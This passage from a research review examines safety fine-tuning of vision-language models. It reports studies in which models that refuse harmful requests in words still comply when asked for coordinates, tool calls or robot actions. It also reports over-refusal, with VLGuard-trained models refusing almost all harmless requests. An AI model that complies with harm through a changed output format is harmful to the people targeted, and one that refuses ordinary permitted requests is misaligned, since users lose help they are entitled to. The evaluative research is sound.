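Contrastive pairs prevent a model from relying on the text alone, but it can still rely on the picture alone. A model that warned the user whenever the picture showed chocolate would answer both halves of the dog pair correctly, but it would also warn someone who sent a picture of chocolate and asked for a brownie recipe. Avoiding that mistake requires examples that pair the same picture with different questions.

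VLGuard has such examples for its harmless pictures. ContraSafe-VL's 32,871 unpaired examples include questions about both original and edited pictures, which may provide some of this contrast. Wu and colleagues built harmless requests with pictures from LLaVA's data. If few of those pictures also appear in harmful requests, a model could learn to use a picture's source as a clue and treat ordinary LLaVA photographs as safe.

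Existing models react to picture features that have nothing to do with danger. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, changing a blank canvas from white to black raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals of harmless but sensitive requests by 22 points. Putting content on a blank canvas of the same size raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals by 28 points but hardly changed GPT-4o mini's.

Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models that Wu and colleagues trained, refused 16 percentage points more often with a large blank canvas than with a small one. A larger picture produces more tokens, so the longer input could have been the cause. To check, the researchers replaced the picture with filler text of a similar token length. Refusals stayed at the text-only rate of 54%, compared with 86% for the large canvas.

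In *SAVeS*, Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026) drew coloured circles on pictures to test whether simple markers affect safety decisions. *The Uncontrolled Variable* reports that a red circle led to refusals 73.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for a white circle in the same place. The effect was strongest when the prompt also told the model to reason about the marker, so part of it may come from the model following that instruction. Still, models seem to associate red with danger even when the scene has not changed.

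ContraSafe-VL may also leave some text shortcuts in place. It has at most 10,115 different paired questions, all from one model, and real users phrase things in many more ways. None of the eight safety benchmarks changes opening words as Chen and colleagues did, so it is unclear how much the pairs reduce the effect of opening words.

The evaluation also reused two models that had helped label the training requests. SingGuard-8B judged whether responses were safe, and Gemma-4-31B identified refusals. If SingGuard consistently makes certain errors, the dataset may teach them to the trained model and the evaluation may then miss them. The other datasets would not have the same advantage. The overlap is only partial because each label needed a second judge's agreement, but an independent judge would make the gaps of about one point more convincing.

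### Checking the reason as well as the response

Paired test sets can expose a model that is cautious about everything. *SafetyPairs* asks models to classify pictures under a written safety policy, and none exceeds 76% accuracy, though the most common mistake is to call both pictures in a pair safe. A model that does this still classifies half of those pictures correctly, so its accuracy hides its failure to tell the two pictures in each pair apart.

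*Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows the opposite problem. Its benchmark, MM-SafetyBench++, includes harmful requests rewritten to have a harmless purpose, such as a request about evading tax that became one about legal ways to reduce it. Two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on VLGuard refused 100% of the harmful requests but answered at most 4.6% of the harmless ones in any category, while the original LLaVA answered at least 99.4%.

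That is much worse than the result in VLGuard's own test, where the mixed version refused only 4.48% of the harmless requests. However, the pairs in MM-SafetyBench++ differ in both wording and pictures, so they don't isolate the picture's effect, unlike those in ContraSafe-VL. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) extends paired testing to conversations, with safe and unsafe versions of the same scenes and text-only versions for comparison.

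A model may get both halves of a pair right for the wrong reason. *SAVeS* therefore uses one score for how often the model refuses or warns in unsafe scenes, and a second for how often it also identifies the actual hazard. The difference between the two is the share of unsafe scenes in which the model refused or warned without identifying that hazard.

Li and Liu (2026), in *EviSafe*, combine this kind of check with changes to the request. Their benchmark has 1,181 scenarios and 2,452 altered versions, and it tests each model in three ways:

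1. The model answers the original request normally.
2. In a separate prompt, it reports what in the text and picture matters for safety, how they are connected and what the right response would be.
3. It answers versions in which the researchers have removed or replaced the evidence of danger, or changed something that should not affect the decision.

Across eleven models, 29.8% of the results combined a correct response with incomplete or incorrect evidence, and only 9.8% combined one with adequate evidence. The models scored an average of about 71 out of 100 for finding the relevant details, both in text and in pictures, but only 43.6 for explaining how the two were connected, which is the skill contrastive pairs are meant to teach.

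The responses counted in the 29.8% figure did not necessarily all come from shortcuts. A model can use the right evidence and still report it badly, or give a convincing explanation that had no influence on its answer. LLaVA-OneVision chose a response of the right severity 27.6% of the time in normal use but only 15.2% in the structured report, so the format may have made the task harder. GPT-5.4 also wrote much of the reference evidence and judged the results. Human reviewers agreed with its judgments 92.5% of the time for normal responses and 84.3% for evidence.

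The altered versions are a more direct check because they show how the model responds when the evidence changes. Qwen3-VL-8B was cautious about the dangerous version and helpful with the safe version in 55.2% of the relevant pairs. It helped without a refusal or a clear warning in 34.0% of the original unsafe cases. The same model scored 92.03% on the benchmarks Wu and colleagues used, before further training. The requests and judges differ, but the contrast suggests that those benchmarks miss many of its failures.

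A model must also keep its answer when a change doesn't matter. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at switching from caution to help when the danger disappeared, doing so in 58.4% of cases. But when the decision should have stayed the same, it kept the right kind of response in only 62.4% of cases, compared with 81.8% for Qwen3-VL-235B.

ContraSafe-VL's pairs train only the first of these abilities, because the researchers kept a pair only when the new picture changed the label. Li and Liu recommend training on both kinds of change but have not tried it. For the dog question, that would mean adding a photograph of the same chocolate in a different wrapper, with the same warning as the right answer.

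## Refusing in words but pointing on request

In all the experiments so far, models answered in sentences. Many vision-language models can also answer with a location in the picture, an ability called visual grounding. If a user asks where the fire extinguisher is, the model returns a point on it or a box around it. A box is represented by four numbers. In the format used in Google's developer guide *Spatial reasoning*, they give the positions of the box's edges on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

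Software, rather than a person, often reads these numbers. According to *PointRL* (2026), a point can serve as a click or as the target of a robot's movement. In *Towards GUI Agents* (2026), a model receives a screenshot and an instruction and returns an action with a box, such as a click inside it. Developers can also pass coordinates directly to a robot's control interface, according to Google's developer page *Gemini Robotics ER*. A harmful box may be the last step before the action, whereas someone who reads a harmful sentence still has to decide whether to act on it.

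The form of the answer is therefore part of a safety dataset's coverage, and VLGuard and the other datasets described so far contain only answers in words. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether models trained to refuse in words also refuse when asked to answer with points or boxes.

### One request, two forms of answer

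The researchers built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The requests in each pair share a picture and a purpose, but one asks for an answer in words and the other asks for a point or box in the model's usual format. The model should refuse both.

The pairs come from three existing benchmarks:

- **Direct harm** (659 pairs, from VLSU). The picture is harmless, but the request has a harmful purpose. Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrote each request so that the answer is something visible in the picture.
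- **Social bias** (14,578 pairs, from BBQ-V). The question asks which person in a scene fits a stereotype, and nothing in the picture gives the answer.
- **Physical safety** (164 pairs, from Asimov-2.0). Gemini turned safety rules for robots into requests to cause the harm that the rules are meant to prevent. The target is a person, the robot itself or property.

Shayegani and colleagues report results for the three kinds of harm separately. Stereotype questions make up 95% of the pairs, so a pooled figure would show little about the other two.

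Gemini 3.5 Flash, also one of the models tested, judged the answers. For coordinate requests, it received the picture with the model's points and boxes drawn on it. An answer counted as a refusal if it explicitly refused, was empty, or boxed something clearly irrelevant or safe. A model that tried to comply but couldn't find the target might be counted as refusing, so the real refusal rates in coordinates may be even lower than the measured ones.

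A model can decline more easily when it answers in words than when it has to give coordinates. One example in the paper is the question of which group of people in a picture uses drugs. In words, the model can reply that the picture doesn't show this, which counts as a refusal. A coordinate format has no obvious place for such a reply.

### Lower refusal in every model

The table shows how often each model refused the harmful requests without any safety instructions.

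| Model | Words, direct harm (%) | Words, social bias (%) | Words, physical safety (%) | Coordinates, direct harm (%) | Coordinates, social bias (%) | Coordinates, physical safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6 | 88.9 | 86.0 | 74.1 | 40.9 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.8 | 73.4 | 27.4 | 7.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Molmo2-8B | 45.3 | 42.3 | 39.6 | 1.6 | 21.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.0 | 88.8 | 45.7 | 9.7 | 15.0 | 4.9 |
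| VisionReasoner-7B | 41.0 | 86.1 | 20.1 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Average | 62.9 | 75.9 | 43.8 | 19.4 | 16.7 | 12.7 |

Every model refused less often in coordinates than in words, for all three kinds of harm. The average refusal rates in coordinates are higher than most of the models' own rates because Claude Sonnet 4.6 raises them so much. Without it, they would be about 6%, 11% and 6%.

The gap between refusal rates in words and in coordinates ranges from 17 points to more than 85. Both extremes come from VisionReasoner, whose gap was largest on social bias and smallest on physical safety, where it refused little in either form. A model's refusal rate in words also poorly predicts its rate in coordinates. Claude and Qwen3-VL refused almost the same share of stereotype questions in words, but Claude refused 40.9% in coordinates and Qwen3-VL only 15.0%.

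Shayegani and colleagues tested whether the models just needed a way to decline by adding safety instructions for the four models that accept a system prompt. In one version, they told the model not to help with dangerous or unethical requests. In the other, they also allowed it to refuse by returning placeholder coordinates for a tiny box in the top-left corner of the picture.

The placeholder option helped Claude most, raising its refusal rate in coordinates on physical safety from 39.6% to 73.2%. On direct harm, Gemini's rate rose from 7.7% to 35.4% and Qwen3-VL's from 9.7% to 39.5%, though Qwen3-VL's rate fell slightly on social bias. VisionReasoner stayed below 5% throughout. Under every instruction, all four models still refused less often in coordinates than in words. The placeholder instruction also made Qwen3-VL refuse, in words, 43.7% of a set of harmless requests, none of which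 it had refused before. Not having a way to decline evidently explains part of the gap in some models, but not most of it.

VisionReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a box, which makes its failures easier to examine. On social bias, it wrote reasoning in favor of refusal for 64.5% of requests but drew a box for more than 99%. On direct harm, it wrote such reasoning for only 12.5% of requests, although it refused 41.0% of the same requests when answering in words. Asking for a box can apparently make a model less likely to raise the problem, as well as less likely to refuse.

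More recent models show a similar gap when they control a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but 19% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot arm from camera images. When six of the models controlled a physical robot in the same way, they refused in 18% of 612 trials.

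Poor object recognition can't be the only cause of the robot results. Sun and colleagues found that the most common failure was misidentifying an object, as when a model described a doll as a bag, but even when the prompt named the objects, the refusal rate in simulation was 18%. The study has only five tasks, each with one wording. In four of them, a model can spot the danger only by recognising the objects and working out what might happen.

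### Adding refusals in coordinate form

Shayegani and colleagues suspected that the gap came from the training data, since safety training teaches refusals in text while grounding data teaches the model to give locations. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 3,068 examples of three kinds:

1. **Refusals** (120). Of these, 100 respond to harmful requests for coordinates and 20 to harmful requests for an answer in words.
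2. **Harmless look-alikes** (1,400). These resemble the harmful requests but deserve an answer. For instance, a question about which of two people is the researcher becomes answerable once the text states what each of them does. The original Qwen3-VL wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones that didn't refuse.
3. **Ordinary grounding data** (1,548). These are everyday requests to locate objects, included to preserve that ability.

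Refusals make up 4% of this mixture, compared with two thirds of VLGuard's pairs. Using the model's own answers for the look-alikes also avoids pulling the model towards another model's style during training.

The main version of the fine-tuned model answers a harmful request for coordinates with a refusal in words. A second version keeps the coordinate format by returning a placeholder box with the refusal in its text label. This suits software that can't process a plain sentence, but the software still has to recognise the placeholder, or it might click in the corner of the screen.

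In the main version, refusal in coordinates rose from 9.7% to 96.5% on direct harm and from 15.0% to 92.8% on social bias. Accuracy on PointArena, a test of ordinary pointing, hardly changed, going from 65.5% to 65.4%. The model refused at most 3.7% of the harmless look-alikes in either form. On MOSSBench, whose requests come from a separate source, over-refusal worsened from 15.3% to 24.7%, a far smaller increase than after VLGuard or Think in Safety.

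Gemini wrote the direct-harm test requests and the training requests under the same procedure, so this test has the same weakness as VLGuard's own. The physical-safety set is a harder check because the training data included no examples from it. On that set, refusal in coordinates rose from 4.9% to 68.9%, higher than the original model's 45.7% refusal rate in words.

Most of the remaining failures involve requests to damage objects. The fine-tuned model refused 97.2% of requests to harm a person, but only 59.0% of requests to damage the robot and 64.0% of requests to damage property. The physical-safety set has no matching set of harmless requests, so it can't show whether the model has become too cautious about robots in general.

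The placeholder version of Qwen3-VL did better on this set, refusing 89.6%, but its training data had 300 refusals instead of 120. VisionReasoner allows a cleaner comparison because both of its versions were trained on the same examples. Its version trained to refuse in words refused 85.4%, while its placeholder version refused 72.6%. The extra refusals in the training data are therefore a likelier reason for Qwen3-VL's better result than the placeholder format.

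### Taking away one form at a time

The most informative experiment removes all the safety data in one form, meaning both the refusals and the harmless look-alikes, and retrains Qwen3-VL from the start. The three training sets contained:

| Training examples | Full mixture | Words only | Coordinates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of requests for words | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Refusals of requests for coordinates | 100 | 0 | 100 |
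| Harmless look-alikes, words | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Harmless look-alikes, coordinates | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Ordinary grounding data | 1,548 | 1,548 | 1,548 |

The next table gives refusal rates for harmful requests involving direct harm, social bias and physical safety, in that order. The last column shows over-refusal.

| Training | Refusals in coordinates (%) | Refusals in words (%) | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused (%) |
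|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 / 15.0 / 4.9 | 78.0 / 88.8 / 45.7 | 15.3 |
| Full mixture | 96.5 / 92.8 / 68.9 | 92.9 / 93.0 / 79.9 | 24.7 |
| Words only | 1.8 / 0.0 / 3.0 | 86.5 / 88.3 / 63.4 | 27.3 |
| Coordinates only | 94.2 / 91.7 / 71.3 | 95.6 / 96.3 / 84.8 | 55.0 |

Safety training in words made the model less safe when asked for coordinates than it was before. On social bias, it refused about 2,190 of the 14,578 requests for coordinates before the training and at most seven afterwards. Safety training in coordinates improved refusal in both forms, and it raised refusal in words more than the full mixture did.

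The words-only model's refusals in words rose by 8.5 points on direct harm and almost 18 points on physical safety, so a developer who checked only its answers in words would have seen an improvement and missed the damage.

However, the two runs differed in quantity as well as form, with 20 refusals in the words-only run and 100 in the coordinates-only run. Shayegani and colleagues argue that quantity alone can't explain the failure to transfer, because 20 refusals were enough to improve refusal in words. That is reasonable for direct harm, but it doesn't apply to social bias. None of the 20 refusals concerned stereotypes, and refusal of stereotype questions didn't improve in words either.

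The ordinary grounding data are a bigger complication. In the words-only run, the training data included 1,548 requests for coordinates, and every one had an answer. The model could fit these data perfectly by always giving coordinates when asked, whatever the purpose. This shortcut would explain why the rate of refusal in coordinates fell. If refusals in words had simply failed to carry over, the rate should have stayed near its starting point. A similar shortcut may explain Zong and colleagues' text-only run, in which every request with a picture had an answer.

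The coordinates-only run, by contrast, included no requests for answers in words, so it didn't teach the model to answer such requests regardless of purpose. Some of the one-way transfer may therefore come from how the two training mixtures were designed. Researchers could test this by training on refusals in words without any grounding data, or by adding many ordinary questions answered in words to the coordinates-only run.

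Another of their ablations shows that the model does use the form of the requested answer to decide whether to refuse. They removed all the examples in which the model gave real coordinates but kept the refusals, so every request for coordinates in the training data led to a refusal. The resulting model refused every harmless look-alike that asked for coordinates, and its PointArena accuracy fell to 6.7%. Its over-refusal rate on MOSSBench, where requests are in words, was only 30.3%.

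The paper attributes that result to a loss of grounding ability, since the judge counts empty answers as refusals. But that can't fully explain it, because when the same mixture used placeholder refusals, the model kept a PointArena accuracy of 52.5% and still refused at least 95% of the harmless look-alikes in coordinates.

Even if the grounding data caused the drop, the words-only run is a realistic warning because it reproduces a likely training setup on a small scale. Developers who teach a model to point probably use large amounts of data in which every request has an answer, and the model learns to refuse mainly from training in words.

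Harmless examples also need to cover both forms. In the coordinates-only run, the 400 look-alikes kept over-refusal in coordinates below 5%, but refusals spread to requests in words, where the look-alikes did little to prevent them and over-refusal was 55.0%. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) reports a related result for text models answering multiple-choice questions. Training on refusals in that format alone made a model refuse harmless multiple-choice questions too. Adding matched harmless questions removed the problem and preserved the safety gain.

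Ordinary data can't replace the look-alikes, a few hundred harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Without them, the model kept its PointArena accuracy but refused 91.3% of MOSSBench and every harmless stereotype-related request for coordinates. When the researchers instead removed the 1,548 ordinary grounding examples, PointArena accuracy was 66.7%, slightly higher than with the full mixture. The look-alikes were enough to preserve both the model's ability to point and its willingness to do so.

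### Why refusal spreads in one direction

One reason may be that the model still learned to refuse in words during the coordinates-only run. The 100 refusals in that run answered requests for coordinates, but they were written as sentences, so the model practised the kind of reply it needs when a harmful question calls for an answer in words. Refusing a request for a box requires replying with a sentence instead of coordinates, and the words-only run included no examples of this.

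The model's internal states suggest a second reason. Shayegani and colleagues measured them along the refusal direction, which here runs from the average state for harmless text requests, $\mu_0$, to the average for harmful ones, $\mu_1$. The position of a state $h$, taken at the last token of a request, is 0 at the harmless average and 1 at the harmful average:

$$P(h) = \frac{(h - \mu_0)\cdot(\mu_1 - \mu_0)}{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert^2}$$

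In the original Qwen3-VL, harmful requests for coordinates averaged 0.23 and harmless ones 0.15, so the model barely distinguished between them on this scale. Harmful requests for words were closer to the harmful end. After training on the full mixture, the averages for coordinate requests rose to 0.56 for harmful ones and 0.25 for harmless ones. VisionReasoner changed in the same way, from 0.08 to 0.49 for harmful requests and from 0.04 to 0.11 for harmless ones.

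These positions suggest how one-way transfer could work. Many harmful requests for words are already close to the point at which the model refuses, so a little training pushes them past it without moving requests for coordinates far enough. Training on coordinates has to move states much further in the same direction, which could also move requests for words past that point. The researchers measured only the original and fully trained models. Measuring the words-only and coordinates-only models would test this explanation.

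Studies of other output forms partly support the account. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found that when text models had to answer with a single letter, their internal refusal signal did not build up as usual. The effect was clear in one model but weak in the other.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five language models matched requests with and without tools, such as functions for making bank transfers or changing school grades. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The refusal signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and a weak signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. The researchers also tried to restore the signal.

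Returning the weak signal to its level in chat prevented 90% of the unsafe calls in Gemma 3 but only 13% to 34% in the other four models. It should have prevented most of them if the weak signal were the main cause. When it did prevent unsafe calls, the models mostly stopped calling tools instead of making safer calls. Gupta and colleagues changed the wording of the requests along with the tools, so their comparison is less controlled than the one between words and coordinates. Still, the result makes it doubtful that the strength of this one signal fully explains why refusal fails to transfer.

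Training a model to refuse in the same form as its output can also work when that output is physical action. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned robot models on safe tasks and demonstrations of refusal, in which the arm begins to approach and then returns to its resting position. On a physical robot, one model completed 39.6% of unsafe tasks after training on safe tasks alone and 0.4% after training that included refusals. Its success rate on safe tasks was about the same, at 46.0% without refusal training and 47.4% with it.

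In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in tasks whose safe and unsafe versions look nearly identical, such as handing a baby a toy versus a knife. *HazardArena* interprets this as surface pattern matching. Training on refusals in the right form taught the robot to stop, but it had not fully learned which details make an action dangerous.

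## How much safety data is enough, and what it carries over to

The gap between refusing in words and refusing in coordinates is a gap in coverage, and every safety dataset has other coverage gaps. Developers can't collect an example of every harmful request that users might send with a picture, so they rely on the training to generalize to requests it did not include. A larger dataset helps only if the training generalizes in this way or the extra examples fill the gaps.

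### What the method assumes

Let $z$ be the kind of request, meaning its harm, wording, language, image-text combination and output form. Let $h$ be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is not. $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{use}}$ are probabilities in the training data and in actual use. Safety fine-tuning then rests on three assumptions:

1. Coverage: users send only kinds of request that the training data contains, so $P_{\text{use}}(z) > 0$ implies $P_{\text{train}}(z) > 0$.
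2. Stability: any feature $s$ that the model relies on predicts harm equally well in both settings, so $P_{\text{use}}(h=1 \mid s) = P_{\text{train}}(h=1 \mid s)$.
3. Correct labels: the target response is a refusal or warning when $h = 1$ and an ordinary answer when $h = 0$.

Whether a dataset covers every kind of request depends on how finely one divides requests into kinds. No dataset has full coverage at the finest division, because every new photograph is a new kind. In practice, a request only needs to be close enough to the training examples for the model to treat it the same way, and only testing can show whether it is. The link between a feature and harm needs to stay stable only if the model uses that feature. For example, if a model ignores a request's opening words, a change in their link to harm doesn't matter.

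Training data can lack coverage even when the cue it teaches is stable. Harmful words indicate harm as reliably in a picture as in a typed question, but Hu and colleagues' training data contained only text. On requests with harmful words inside a picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B did much worse after training on this data than after training on VLGuard.

Stability can also fail when coverage holds. In the invented training set described earlier, 100 of the 2,000 harmful requests open with "what". Suppose users send the same kinds of request, so the training data still covers them, but open half of the harmful ones with "what". A model that answers every request opening with "what" would then refuse only 50% of the harmful requests, down from 95% on the training set.

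### Size and range

The table compares five datasets, mostly using figures that *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compiled. BeaverTails-V is another public collection of harmful requests with pictures.

| Dataset | Size | Harm categories | Subcategories | What the labels give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | about 3,000 | 4 | 9 | a refusal or an answer |
| BeaverTails-V | 30,414 | 9 | 20 | three levels of safety and a preferred response |
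| ContraSafe-VL | 53,101 | 12 | none | harmful or harmless, and a preferred response |
| SPA-VL | 100,788 | 13 | 53 | a preferred response |
| SafeAtlas-VL | 1,503,284 | 15 | 55 | five levels of safety |

The sizes are not directly comparable. SafeAtlas-VL's 1.5 million examples come from about 747,000 pictures, because judgments of a picture, of a request about it and of a response to that request count as separate examples. The dataset's purpose also differs, since Wang and colleagues use it to train moderation models, which rate the danger of a request or response instead of answering the user.

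A safety dataset can cover many categories but have few examples of some. Only 689 of ContraSafe-VL's 28,676 harmful requests concern privacy, and 1,569 concern suicide or self-harm. Yet Wu and colleagues report that, of the datasets they compared, ContraSafe-VL gave the best safety scores in all six VLSBench categories, including privacy and self-harm. Having few examples of a category therefore doesn't necessarily make a model weak in it.

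### What more examples buy

Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 safety examples, keeping the amount of ordinary data constant. A small number of examples was enough for plainly harmful text questions. The model needed more when such questions came with an instruction meant to prevent a refusal, and it still sometimes complied. With the full set, its attack success rate on AdvBench fell from 6.45% to 0.19% for plain requests and from 78.27% to 12.31% for requests with the added instruction.

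The plain requests were an easy test, since the model already refused most of them before training. The results Zong and colleagues describe also come from text-only benchmarks, so they don't show how many examples a model needs to handle harmful pictures. Because the amount of ordinary data stayed the same, adding safety data also raised its share of the mixture. With the usual 5,000 ordinary examples, that share would rise from about 2% to more than a quarter.

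Wu and colleagues measured a longer curve on Qwen2-VL-7B, using both pictures and text:

| Preference examples from ContraSafe-VL | Safe responses (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.90 | 4.06 |
| 5,000 | 91.35 | 5.01 |
| 10,000 | 93.21 | 7.02 |
| 20,000 | 95.85 | 8.86 |
| 30,000 | 96.73 | 8.46 |
| 50,000 | 96.40 | 7.21 |
| 53,101 (all) | 96.89 | 6.26 |

The curve covers preference training only. Supervised training on 20,000 examples had already brought the model to 87.14% safe responses, and the first 1,000 preference examples added less than a point. By 20,000 preference examples, the model had made 89% of its eventual gain. The remaining 33,000 added only about one percentage point, but this cut the share of unsafe responses by a quarter, from 4.15% to 3.11%.

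Over-refusal peaked at 20,000 examples and then fell by almost a third. The model may have first become more cautious in general and learned finer distinctions later. More examples also meant more training steps, since each run went through its data once. Training repeatedly on a small subset for as many steps as the full run would show whether the variety of examples or the length of training reduced over-refusal.

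More safety data can also make a model less useful. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, added 200, 1,000 or 5,000 preferred responses from SPA-VL to 5,000 ordinary examples and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each mixture. They tested the models on their own benchmark, which covers truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. Safety and the overall score kept improving as they added data, but truthfulness declined. They treat truthfulness as a sign of general ability because it includes tasks such as recognising objects and reasoning about scenes.

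Safety data rose from 4% to 50% of the training mixture in this experiment, so the decline might come from its share of the mixture instead of its amount. To examine this, Zhang and colleagues kept VLGuard fixed and varied the amount of ordinary data. The original model scored 61.27 on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Training on VLGuard alone lowered the score to 50.79, and adding 8,000 ordinary examples raised it to 59.10. With 15,000 ordinary examples the score was 58.03, so the further data did not remove the remaining loss. Zong and colleagues had found no such loss after training on VLGuard, but they used different tests of visual ability.

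The content of the examples can matter more than their number. Zhang and colleagues compared models trained on VLGuard and on 2,000 preferred responses from SPA-VL, using the same training settings. On attacks that combine text and pictures, the VLGuard model scored 99.63 for safety and the SPA-VL model scored 57.50. The SPA-VL model did better at identifying risks in a picture, which requires an answer, scoring 76.75 against 67.26. Zhang and colleagues attribute both differences to VLGuard's high proportion of refusals.

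A simple formula shows why size alone can't make up for missing kinds of request. Let $u$ be the share of harmful requests in use that belong to missing kinds, $f_0$ the failure rate on those, and $f(n)$ the failure rate on the others after $n$ training examples. The overall failure rate is

$$(1-u)\,f(n) + u\,f_0$$

Suppose a tenth of harmful requests are of kinds missing from the training data, and the model fails on 40% of them, about the rate at which a VLGuard-trained model failed on dangerous combinations of harmless text and pictures. The overall failure rate then cannot fall below 4%, even if $f(n)$ reaches zero. More of the same data could get it below 4% only if the training carried over to the missing kinds and lowered $f_0$.

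### Refusing a harm that was not in the training data

Zong and colleagues tested whether safety fine-tuning carries over to a type of harm missing from the training data. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 of VLGuard's images plus 5,000 ordinary examples. In one version they drew the 500 at random, and in the other they first removed everything related to privacy. The model trained without privacy examples still refused every privacy-related case among the test set's harmful pictures.

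With only 69 such pictures, a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. Still, the model did not need privacy examples to pass this test. Zong and colleagues call the result a promising sign that safety training generalises to new kinds of harm.

It could also mean that VLGuard's categories are similar. Since GPT-4V wrote all the requests, a model could learn that style from requests about violence and recognise it in requests about privacy. The pictures overlap too, because most of VLGuard's photographs come from a Flickr collection whose subjects include religion, violence and medical conditions. Removing one category therefore leaves many similar pictures behind.

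To tell whether a model refuses requests because they are harmful or because they look like refused training examples, a test has to vary harm and appearance independently. It needs four groups of requests: harmful and harmless ones that look like the refused training examples, and harmful and harmless ones that look like the answered examples. A model that responds to harm will refuse both harmful groups, while one that responds to appearance will refuse both groups that look like refused examples. The privacy test can't distinguish these models because it has only harmful requests that look like refused examples, which both would refuse.

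Chen and colleagues' rewording experiment comes close to this design for categories that were in the training data. The table gives refusal rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B with VLGuard mixed into its training.

| Request | Wording closer to refused examples (%) | Wording closer to answered examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99.77 | 70.14 |
| Harmless | 91.76 | 4.48 |

Averaged over the two columns, the refusal rate was 37 points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Averaged over the two rows, it was 58 points higher for requests worded more like the refused examples. Both harmfulness and wording affected refusals, but wording had the larger effect. The comparison is rough because the original requests did not all share one opening word. Testing the same four groups for a category left out of the training would show how much of the privacy result comes from recognising a threat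 to privacy.

FigStep consists of harmful requests shown as pictures of text, with no harmless requests for comparison. *DREAM* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added harmless requests in the same format. Before training on VLGuard, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered all the harmless requests and gave unsafe responses to 62% of the harmful ones. Afterwards, it refused every request in both groups, as did two sizes of InternVL2.

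On this evidence, the perfect FigStep scores show that the models refuse the format, not that they read the request. On MOSSBench, whose harmless requests take many forms, LLaVA's refusals rose from 2% to 82%. Using a different amount of ordinary training data might change these figures, but unless a new benchmark includes harmless requests of the same kind, a safety score on it is weak evidence that the training carries over.

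Better training can teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the method Liu and colleagues propose, a teacher model lists the risks in the picture and in the text separately, then writes a response that takes them into account. A student model learns from those responses and from preference training based on the teacher's scores. After this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 8% of the harmful FigStep requests and refused 4% of the harmless ones. Its attack success rate is higher than VLGuard's zero, but the model is far more useful.

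### Training in English, testing in ten languages

In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three vision-language models on English safety data and tested them in ten languages. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over all ten languages, before and after ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model.

| Model | Harm in the picture, before (%) | After (%) | Harm in the text, before (%) | After (%) |
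|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.08 | 8.06 | 29.30 | 6.91 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 23.61 | 13.49 | 16.21 | 7.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.71 | 17.66 | 19.57 | 9.26 |

English is only one of the ten languages, so it alone can't account for reductions of 42% to 76% in the average. Refusal learned in English evidently carries over to other languages.

Shi and colleagues also propose a more selective method, which trains only the neurons that respond to harm in both text and pictures, in English and at least one other language. These make up about 0.03% of the model. Training them lowered Qwen3-VL's rate for harmful pictures further, to 10.04%. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 19.29%, which is more than half of that improvement, so much of the carry-over does not depend on finding these particular neurons.

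Results in some languages were worse than the averages. On MultiJail, a separate set of 315 text requests in each language, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-VL's rate in English, Chinese and Bengali but raised it in Javanese from 5.71% to 8.57%, a difference of nine requests that may be chance. After the selective method, the rate for harmful pictures was 20.63% with Finnish requests and 7.54% with English ones. In Llama 3.2, the rate for pictures with Norwegian requests rose from 9.52% to 11.11%.

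The choice of judge also affects how safe these models appear. Shi and colleagues counted an attack as successful unless their judge model, Qwen-Guard, labeled the response safe. Qwen-Guard agreed with human raters about 93% of the time. For the selectively trained Qwen3-VL on harmful pictures, the attack success rate was 10.04% with Qwen-Guard and 1.70% with Llama Guard. The effect has the same direction under both judges, which makes the carry-over more credible than any single percentage.

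Growing caution is a less likely explanation here than it was for FigStep. After full training, Qwen3-VL refused 15 of 218 ordinary requests with pictures, the same number as before, and 4 of 300 harmless requests chosen to seem risky. Gemma's refusals of the ordinary requests rose from 4 to 19. But both tests are in English, and a model that had become overcautious only in Finnish or Arabic would pass them. They therefore can't replace the four-group test, which is missing here too.

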